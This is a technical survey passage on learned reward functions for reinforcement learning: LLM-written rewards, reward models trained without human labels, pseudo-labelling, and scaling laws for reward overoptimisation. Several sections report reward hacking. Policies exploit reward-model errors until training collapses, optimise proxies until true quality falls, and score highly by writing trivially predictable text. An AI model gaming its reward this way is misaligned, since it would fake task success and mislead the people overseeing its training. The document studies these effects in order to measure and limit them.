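The final rewards led to better agents than expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks. The training statistics helped because they showed GPT-4 which part of a reward was failing. When the prompt included only the fitness scores, performance on nine of the tasks dropped by 28.6% on average.

No person labels episodes in this process, but the fitness function provides a correct evaluation whenever the search needs one. On 20 of the tasks, it measures only whether the robot succeeded. Eureka therefore starts with an exact definition of success and searches for a reward that is easier to learn from. This helps because an agent that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from a success-or-failure reward. Working out what a person wants from a few labels is a different problem. If a person replaced the fitness function and watched ten episodes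 from each of 400 agents, they would have to make 4,000 judgments, which would take about 67 hours at a minute each.

Several later methods depend on similar information. *EvoNav* (2026) describes a robot navigation system that gives the language model several performance measures for each candidate reward. In *Text2Touch* (2025), generated rewards for robot hands with touch sensors worked only when the prompt supplied a success bonus and a penalty for dropping the object, and the language model could adjust the size of both. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that the human effort in such systems shifts from writing the reward to defining the measure of success.

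Written comments from a person can replace a fitness function. In one Eureka experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise the reward. The resulting agent ran a bit more slowly than the one from the automatic search but had a more stable gait, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it. Text2Reward uses comments similarly, generating one new reward program per round.

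*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these comments contribute. The goal was an agent that wins races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while driving fairly, and the search had no access to a measure of success. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs, and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs to find the best, and one of the researchers commented on that agent's driving. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or off the track than agents trained on Sony's expert-designed reward.

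All ten runs of this system produced a valid final agent. A version modelled on Text2Reward, with one program per round and the same kind of comments, succeeded in eight of ten runs. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten runs succeeded. Ten runs are too few to distinguish ten successes from eight, but the drop to three is unlikely to be chance. The expert's comments, one per round and four in all, therefore helped a great deal, even though GPT-4.1's choices between agents agreed with people's choices 74% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (79%). Besides showing which agent is better, as a comparison does, a comment can describe what is wrong, much as the explanations did for GPT-3 in the Ultimatum Game.

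Newer language models can sometimes write the success measure as well. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote success checks for 18 simulated robot tasks from the task instructions and the simulator's documentation. On 900 episodes, its checks agreed with the official ones about 96% to 98% of the time. Such checks remove much of the hidden supervision in Eureka's approach, at least when the simulator can directly report facts such as whether the robot is holding the right object.

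Medical treatment is harder to reduce to such a check. In *medR* (2026), reward programs written directly by several language models gave consistently poor results on clinical tasks. An agent using GPT-5's reward program for sepsis treatment scored 0.73 on a measure of survival but only 0.50 on a measure of competence, which suggests it pursued patient survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

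## Experiments that replace most or all human labels

If a pretrained model already computes what a reward depends on, a predictor built on it should need few target labels, or none. Researchers have tested this by training on comparisons that a program can construct, by computing a reward from a language model's word probabilities, and by using a predictor trained on a few labeled episodes to label the rest. Most of these experiments remove only target labels, not the upstream labels used in post-training.

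### Real and mismatched text

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split passages of mathematical web text into an opening and a continuation. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model to score the true continuation of each opening above those from the other passages in the batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons without any human judgment. Each training run used 11 million tokens.

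With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model without instruction tuning, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points over the same model with an untrained head. Accuracy rose by up to 16.1 points on mathematics, and by up to 5.4 points on safety even though the training text was mathematical. These gains come from the best point of each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic. The resulting scores were modest, at 36.2% for the Llama model and 57.0% for an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

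The wrong continuations have to be hard to reject. When Fan and colleagues split passages only at the ends of sentences, the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. This rule discarded many passages, and those left in a batch mostly came from unrelated pages, so the model could identify the right continuation by topic alone. Splitting in mid-sentence kept neighbouring passages from the same page, so the model had to learn which continuation followed.

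Fan and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model built on Qwen. The table gives the trained Llama model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen model with an untrained head | 39.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen model trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% |
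| Skywork 3B, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs | 43.9% | 81.9% |

On MATH, an untrained head with random weights produced 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained, and training on web text added the other 2.1. An improvement after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence for a label-free reward unless the experiment includes a control like the untrained head.

### Captions with one detail changed

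Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to images in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They froze Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, and averaged its hidden states over the words of a response. A linear head turned this average into a score. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the head has 2,048 weights.

The training data paired captions that people had written for web images with altered copies. If a caption mentions two brown horses beside a red fence, for example, the altered copy might make the fence blue. In a set of 15,000 pairs, 65% of the altered copies had different words for things like colour, number or position. Another 17% ended with the last part of a different caption, 10% had sentences reordered and some dropped, and 8% were replaced entirely with captions of other images. A program can make 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds.

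If $s_i^+$ is the score of a real caption and $s_j^-$ the score of an altered one, the loss for a batch of $B$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log\left(1 + e^{-0.1\,(s_i^+ - s_j^-)}\right).$$

With $B = 8$, this makes 64 comparisons. Eight compare a caption with its own altered copy, and the other 56 compare a caption with an altered copy of a different caption.

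In a simplified model, the head learns more from slightly edited captions than from captions of other images. Suppose that 90% of captions get a certain detail right, whatever the picture. Captions of other images then get it right as often as the real caption does, so the head learns from them which topics suit the picture but nothing about the detail. If the real caption is instead compared with a copy that reverses the detail, the real caption has the correct version in 90% of pairs, and the best-fitting score gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, in favour of the correct version. The gap favours the correct version whenever more than half of the captions are right. In practice, a model trained only on captions of other images reached 99% accuracy on its training task but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark.

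Using wrong captions written by a language model as the rejected examples also failed. A head trained to prefer human captions to these model-written ones scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. It had learned to tell human writing from model writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote both responses.

### Choosing the layer with labelled data

The best features always came from a layer before the last. In the 4-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, they came from six layers below the top. A head there was right 63.3% of the time, 5.8 points more than a head on the last layer (57.5%). None of the changes Li and colleagues made to the loss, the number of pairs or the length of training shifted the benchmark score by more than 1.4 points.

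Li and colleagues did need labels to choose the layer. They used Multimodal RewardBench, which has 4,711 labelled pairs, and the 5.8-point gain is on five categories of the same benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use for any choice, the gain over the last layer was 2.1 points overall and 7.4 points on pairs that test for hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that are not in the picture.

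On VL-RewardBench, the head on the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4%, 6.6 points more than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On two other benchmarks, the head and GPT-4o nearly tied, at 73.3% to 72.8% and 59.9% to 59.7%. The large lead on VL-RewardBench depends on the 60% of its pairs that test for hallucination, which resembles the altered captions. The head got 81.0% of those pairs right, but only 47.5% of the general questions, slightly worse than guessing. The head also did worse than its base model on the one benchmark where Li and colleagues prompted that same Qwen model to judge the responses itself, scoring 59.9% to the prompted model's 64.6%.

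One large error came from the base model. After the same training, the 2-billion-parameter model's head was right on 99.8% of the benchmark's safety and bias questions, compared with 18.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model's head. The smaller model's head gave longer responses lower scores (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger model's head gave them higher scores (+0.44). Repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave the same ordering. Most of the edits leave a caption's length unchanged, so the training pairs had little influence on how length affected the score, which depended mostly on the base model's features.

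### Two heads with the same benchmark score

Li and colleagues trained two heads on different quarters of the altered captions, after sorting the pairs with CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image. The edits clearly lowered CLIP's match score in one quarter but hardly changed it in the other, often because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens and the edit came later.

On Multimodal RewardBench, the two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3%. On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. The order reversed on reasoning pairs, where they scored 63.4% and 56.8%. The 4-billion-parameter model showed a similar gap on hallucination, with the head trained on edits visible to CLIP doing better.

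A formula shows how the choice of pairs determines the reward. Let $d$ be the features of a real caption minus those of an altered one, and $P$ the probability the head gives to the correct order. With a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the weights, the best weights satisfy

$$w = \frac{0.1}{\lambda}\,\text{average}\big[(1-P)\,d\big].$$

The head's weights are thus an average of the differences it trained on, with pairs it still gets wrong counting more. The formula is only approximate here because the researchers' training algorithm does not apply exactly this penalty.

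Suppose an encoder has one feature for whether the colours in a caption are right and another for whether the numbers are right. If one head is trained on colour edits and another on number edits, each uses only the matching feature. On a benchmark where half the pairs contain colour errors and half contain number errors, each head gets the pairs with its kind of error right and guesses on the rest, so both score 75%. But only the head trained on number edits would help check whether a robot has put four cups on a shelf.

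Benchmark scores also did not predict how well a head chose among responses. Li and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model to generate 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions. The 2-billion-parameter model's head picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model's head 74.0%, although the larger model's head had scored higher on VL-RewardBench. Picking the answer to which the 2-billion-parameter model gave the highest probability was correct 76.0% of the time.

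### Learning from the model's own checked errors

The heads had learned to reject artificial errors, but in use they had to choose among responses written by a model. The captions they picked were no better than the one the model would normally write. Li and colleagues therefore changed the training pairs. They generated 16 responses to each prompt, checked them automatically, and trained the head on 3,462 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt.

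This reduced the share of captions mentioning an absent object from about 37% to 32%. The reduction was nearly as large, at 4.1 points, on captioning prompts left out of training. However, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The benchmark pairs contain other models' errors, while 70% of the new training pairs matched a right answer to a question with a wrong one, so the training covered less of what the benchmark tests. With the 4-billion-parameter model, continuing to train the old head on such pairs avoided this drop.

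The improvement in captions is narrow, because the program that labelled the training captions also measured the final result, and it checks only whether certain kinds of object are present. The program also relies on lists of objects that people compiled for each image, so the method still needs human work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes more generally that rewards derived from a model may still depend on references, rules or environments that people created.

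### Reading a reward from word probabilities

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that any language model trained to predict text already contains a general reward model. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of someone who is good at a task. Suppose an expert writer picks each next word $a$ in context $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ reflects all the reward still to come and $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are. A language model computes its word probabilities with the same formula, using its internal word scores in place of $Q$. Training it to predict the expert's text therefore also fits those scores to $Q$.

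The reward for one word is $Q(s,a) - V(s')$, where $s'$ is the context after adding the word and $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Adding this up over a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves

$$R(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole response. $V(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so the better response is the more probable one.

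This is a good reward only if people write better text more often than worse text. It also tends to favour short responses, because every extra token lowers the total. With $\alpha = 1$ and an average probability of 50% per token, a 50-token response scores −35 and a 100-token response scores −69. Li, Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the predicted preference is at most $\alpha H \varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the response's length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With $\alpha = 1$, $H = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1.

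The method nevertheless did well on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. Using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for a Skywork reward model trained on preferences and 64.6% for the best method that prompted the same Qwen model for a verdict. It beat the Skywork model on chat questions (84.7% to 69.5%) but did worse on mathematics, code and safety. However, this Qwen model was instruction-tuned, so its probabilities reflect earlier human judgments of what makes a good answer.

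Reinforcement learning with this reward raised a mathematics model's average score on five tests from 33.0% to 38.8%. Li, Xu and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a random head might have produced some of this gain. According to Li, Xu and colleagues' theory, repeating the process brings no further gain, because the trained model is already optimal for its own reward. They also warn that a model could reinforce its own biases this way.

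*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes another problem, a bias towards trivial text. A word the model is certain to write next has a log-probability of 0, the highest possible, so an agent can earn a high reward by writing whatever is easiest to predict.

Hidden states often contain more usable information than word probabilities. On VL-RewardBench, picking the more probable response was right only 53% to 57% of the time with the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, while linear heads on the same models reached 67% to 68%. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues) also uses hidden states to check answers, because confidence based on word probabilities is often miscalibrated. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) suggests why hidden states work better for reward models trained on preferences. When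 the reward comes from word probabilities, training relies more on the particular words in a response. With a separate head on fixed features, a response affects training only through its hidden states, which can be similar for two answers that say the same thing in different words.

### Finding the first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one normally requires someone to label every step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) derived these labels from a language model's probabilities. The researchers put a plus sign after each step assumed correct and a minus sign after the first step assumed wrong, then measured the probability that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to these signs.

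Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The probability that the first error is in step two is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. It is 0.10 for step one, 0.11 for step three and 0.16 for no error at all, so step two is the best guess.

Judging solutions one at a time this way was not very accurate. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore put several solutions into one prompt, each with its proposed signs, so the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. They trained a copy of the model with LoRA to propose the signs that were most probable together. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model finds the first error, the score rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on the easiest set of problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest.

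The joint probability can be very high when every solution is labeled as having its first error in the same place, because the examples then agree with one another. A model can therefore assign a high joint probability to labels that are consistent but all wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction for this flaw.

When the unsupervised reward model picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy averaged 60.1% over three mathematics tests. Nine reward models trained with labels averaged 60.0% to 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguishes any of them. Reinforcement learning was more informative. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with a version of the reward model that used labels learned to exploit errors in the reward, and training collapsed within 50 steps. Training with the unsupervised version finished without this problem. However, a general 7-billion-parameter model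 eventually exploited both versions, and Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference.

### Extending a few labels to many episodes

After an expert has labelled a few episodes, a program can guess the labels of the rest. In 2020, Konyushkova and colleagues used a crude rule that counts every unlabelled episode as a failure. This can work even though some of the guesses are wrong. Suppose an expert has marked 20 successes, and 200 of 2,000 unlabelled episodes are also successes. Then 20 of the 220 successes, or 9%, have a success label, and none of the failures do. A predictor that can tell successes from failures will give successes a score of about 0.09 and failures 0, so it will rank successes above failures.

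Pseudo-labelling replaces human labels with the predictor's own guesses. A predictor trained on all its own guesses would just reproduce itself, so He and colleagues use only those that meet their 80% confidence threshold. Besides the Llama model described earlier, they tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 175,000 labelled comparisons. Three rounds of pseudo-labelling raised its RewardBench score from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% when all the comparisons had human labels. SURF, a method for simulated robots, also uses pseudo-labels.

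Pseudo-labels did not correct every mistake. On tricky chat questions, where the better answer tends to be shorter, the Gemma model was right 36.0% of the time after training on a subset of the human labels, and 35.7% after three rounds of pseudo-labelling. Training on all the human labels gave only 37.5%, so the pseudo-labels were not the problem. The larger Llama model improved on these questions from 40.8% to 59.2%. Pseudo-labelling can therefore fix some errors if the model is already right about enough similar cases.

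*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) links each new question to the most similar labelled questions, and links every question to the reasoning and answers a model produced for it. A graph neural network, which updates each item's features using those of the items linked to it, then predicts whether a new answer is correct. During reinforcement learning, 20% of the questions had known answers, and the network supplied the reward for the rest.

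A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 77.0% on ten tests, compared with 79.1% when trained with all the labels. But training on the labelled 20% alone gave 75.7%, so the predicted rewards closed 39% of the remaining gap. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they closed 69% of the corresponding gap. Luo and colleagues split each dataset at random into labelled and unlabelled questions, so the unlabelled questions were mostly of kinds the predictor had been trained on. The method also did nearly as well as full labelling on three datasets left out of training.

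Some recent methods train models that write out their judgments. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used unlabelled data to train a reward model to give reasons along with its preferences. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a self-training method that uses no human labels. They note that earlier self-training methods were often unstable and easy for agents to exploit.

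### How confident mistakes spread

A confidence threshold removes a predictor's low-confidence labels but keeps its high-confidence mistakes. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 pairs of answers, and in ten of them the longer answer is worse for a reason the predictor fails to detect. Ten examples are too few to overcome a preference for long answers that the predictor inherited from its base model. Among 9,000 unlabelled pairs, about 90 are of the same kind, and the predictor picks the longer answer in each with 90% confidence, which is enough to pass the threshold. The next round of training then has 90 wrong labels and ten right ones for this kind of pair, which reinforces the mistake. If the expert notices and labels 20 more such pairs, the wrong labels still outnumber the right ones by three to one.

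He and colleagues warn that poor early labels could spread errors in this way. They found that their Gemma model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely after three rounds, which makes a threshold safer overall. But a predictor can be well calibrated on average and still be confident and nearly always wrong on a small group of pairs. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor gets up to 20% of the labels just above an 80% threshold wrong.

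An expert can look for such groups by labelling some of the pairs on which the predictor is most confident. A small random check finds common errors but can miss rare ones. If 1% of the confident labels are wrong, a random check of 50 has a 39% chance of including any of them. Pairs chosen to test for likely confusions, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one, are more useful, as in the gripper example. The expert should also discard the old pseudo-labels before retraining.

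## Scaling studies: model size, number of labels and overoptimization

If pretraining teaches a model most of what a reward depends on, a larger pretrained model might need fewer target labels, which is consistent with Fukuchi and colleagues' theory. Its predicted reward might also remain more accurate when an agent optimises it. Researchers have tested both ideas by training reward models of different sizes on different numbers of comparisons.

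### What size was worth in early reward models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, a model ten times as large would need about a fortieth of the labels to reach the same accuracy.

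Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got a much less favourable exchange rate. For comparisons of how helpful a chatbot's responses were, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. By this formula, a model ten times as large still needs about a third of the labels. If the logarithms are natural, the formula agrees with the earlier study that doubling the labels adds about one point, so the two disagree only about size. Neither rate seems to be general. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summarisation data instead, the formula no longer fitted, and behaviour changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They had also trained all their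 models on public preference data first, so $D$ counts only target labels.

Labellers often disagree, which limits how accurately a model can predict their labels and makes the effect of model size harder to evaluate. On summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and the labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The model was still biased towards long summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. An agent can exploit such a bias. When the researchers optimised summaries lightly against an earlier reward model, people liked the results better. With heavy optimisation, the summaries got worse, and the predicted reward eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

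### How much optimisation a reward withstands

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic study of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid having people judge responses at every level of optimisation for every reward model, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. They labelled the response with the higher gold reward as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs, and kept 10,000 of these pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's responses against each proxy.

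Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original responses. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both, $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward curve later bends down.

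Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-N sampling. The gold reward is 0.8 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, and returns to 0 at $d = 5$. In general, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and has height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The KL divergence at the peak in this example is 6.25, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it to $d = 5$. Reaching it would then take about 200 billion responses, so nobody would reach the decline by sampling.

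For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on size. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimisation and led to a higher peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One of their examples illustrates the decline with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". Choosing from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, however, and the formulas describe averages over many questions.

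Using a larger language model to write the responses made little difference to overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its responses started out better. Its gold reward still peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier, and gave no higher gold reward at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

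The gold reward model had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so it may make some similar mistakes. This would make the proxies look more robust than they would be with human labels. The design also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

### The 2,000-comparison threshold

In the same experiments, proxy reward models of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above this threshold they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. However, the larger models needed almost as many comparisons as the smaller ones before they began to improve.

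Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and could be an artefact of their setup. But they ruled out one simple explanation, that small datasets give the model too few training steps. The table gives the test loss, averaged over model sizes. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

| Training data | Test loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
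| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Four passes over 2,000 comparisons involve as many training steps as one pass over 8,000, but reduced the loss only about a quarter as much, so the proxies benefited more from new comparisons than from repeated ones. Even a loss of 0.655 is modest, since a predictor that is right 64% of the time and always 64% confident would have roughly the same loss.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

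Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the highest gold reward that optimisation can reach grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

Their argument treats optimisation as picking one response from a large pool, and goes as follows.

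1. Each response in the pool has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant.
2. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The most that labels can do is identify the best of the $2pM$ responses. The highest of $n$ normally distributed rewards is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, which limits the gain to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.
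4. Separately, no policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from the original can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its labels are.

Together these steps give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.01$. With 600 comparisons, the labels limit the gain to 2.3, and optimising beyond a KL divergence of 2.6, equivalent to choosing the best of about 34 responses, cannot raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2, and reaching it takes about 16,000 responses. An agent trained on a reward learned from few labels should therefore stay close to its starting behaviour. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound, even when the labels are noisy.

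A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of each. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts, and the largest covered 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the peak gold reward over best-of-N sampling with up to 8,192 responses.

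A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ fits the peaks closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.972 for the largest. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fits much worse (0.803 and 0.571 for the smallest proxy). Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fits the smallest proxy almost equally well, at 0.990, which is too close to tell the two apart. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$. With enough noise added to change a third of the labels, the curve still fit, though less closely.

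Returns diminish quickly along such a curve. For any $a$ and $b$, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so.

The theory explains less than the fit suggests. It assumes that a comparison gives information only about the responses it includes. But all 128 test prompts in the experiment were new, so every gain came from generalising to unlabelled responses, which is the purpose of a pretrained representation. The fraction $p$ only roughly represents this ability, and the theory has no term for the encoder's size or quality. It also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, which the real ones weren't.

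The fits also don't show whether larger models need fewer labels. A high $R^2$ means that the curve has the right shape. A larger model that learned more from the same first labels would have a higher starting level $a$, and one that gained more from each further label would have a larger $b$. The table of results gives $R^2$ for each size but not $a$ or $b$, so we can't tell from it whether the 4-billion-parameter proxy needed fewer comparisons than the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

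### Larger reward models in later experiments

Other experiments mostly support the finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), where researchers collected new preferences and retrained the reward model several times, 160-million-parameter reward models consistently led to higher gold rewards than 70-million-parameter ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly cites a result that a 6.9-billion-parameter language model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

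Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger reward models brought only modest gains when used to train a language model. *RM-R1* (2025) cites two families of reward models, InternLM2 and Skywork, in which the version with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat the one with 20 or 27 billion. The paper's own reward models, which write out their reasoning, gained more from training at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

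A model can also be too large for the number of labels. In *SoliReward* (2025), video reward models improved a lot from 1 to 8 billion parameters but little from 8 to 14 billion. On unfamiliar videos, the 14-billion-parameter model separated good and bad examples less clearly than the 8-billion one, probably because it had overfitted a dataset too small for its size. More labels do not always help. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that using more of a dataset often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the score on RewardBench.

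A more accurate judge can also be a worse reward for training a language model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that output only a verdict with judges that reason first. The reasoning judges did better on fixed test questions, but the verdict-only judges produced the better language model in seven of eight matched runs. Gold quality, measured with a chess-style Elo rating, fell between its peak and the end of training by an average of 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 points with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point drop means that the final model would lose to the peak version about 68% of the time. Larger verdict-only judges gave better results, while size had a less regular effect for reasoning judges.

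### Preference-model pretraining

Model size seems to matter more when a reward model has already learned from other preference data. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on the target labels. In this stage, the model learns from millions of public comparisons drawn from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and from Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism.

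They then trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven target datasets, covering summaries, common sense and ethics. With 500 target pairs, the extra stage clearly improved average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 target pairs, it helped the large models less. Upstream labels thus partly replaced target labels, but only in the larger models.

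The form of the upstream labels also mattered. A model trained to rank forum answers learns a particular order, which it may have to unlearn if the new task ranks things differently. Askell and colleagues therefore turned each comparison into two easier ones. The better answer should score higher when tagged "good" than when tagged "bad", and the worse answer should score higher when tagged "bad". The model then learns whether a tag fits an answer, without learning a single order for all answers. This raised accuracy by about 5 points after training on 500 pairs from the target task, and by about 2 points after training on 5,000.

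In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange comparisons, in which the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. Larger models and those trained on more comparisons were better at detecting deliberately planted flaws, such as factual errors and answers to the wrong question. On questions with a correct answer, more comparisons improved the 72-billion-parameter model on every test but the 1.5-billion-parameter model on none. More comparisons did not improve agreement with subjective preferences at any model size.

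They next trained on 7,000 target comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset, with and without the upstream stage. The table gives accuracy after correcting for length and formatting.

| Test | 7B, target labels only | 7B, upstream and target labels | 72B, target labels only | 72B, upstream and target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 57.7% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| Mathematics | 71.0% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
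| Preferences of chatbot users | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |

When trained on target labels alone, a model ten times as large scored 3 points higher than the smaller one on code and 1 point lower on mathematics. With the upstream stage, it scored 8 points higher on code and 6 points higher on mathematics. The upstream stage therefore helped the larger model more, which fits Askell and colleagues' finding, but this doesn't hold on every test. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, it helped the smaller model more, because the larger one was already right 97% of the time without it.

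Upstream training helped less when there were more target labels. On code, it added 8.6 points to the 72-billion-parameter model with 7,000 target comparisons, 2.9 with 100,000 and 1.3 with 800,000. The three datasets differ in quality as well as size. With upstream training, 7,000 target comparisons gave better results on code than 100,000 without it (69.3% against 67.3%), though the upstream training itself used 15 million comparisons.

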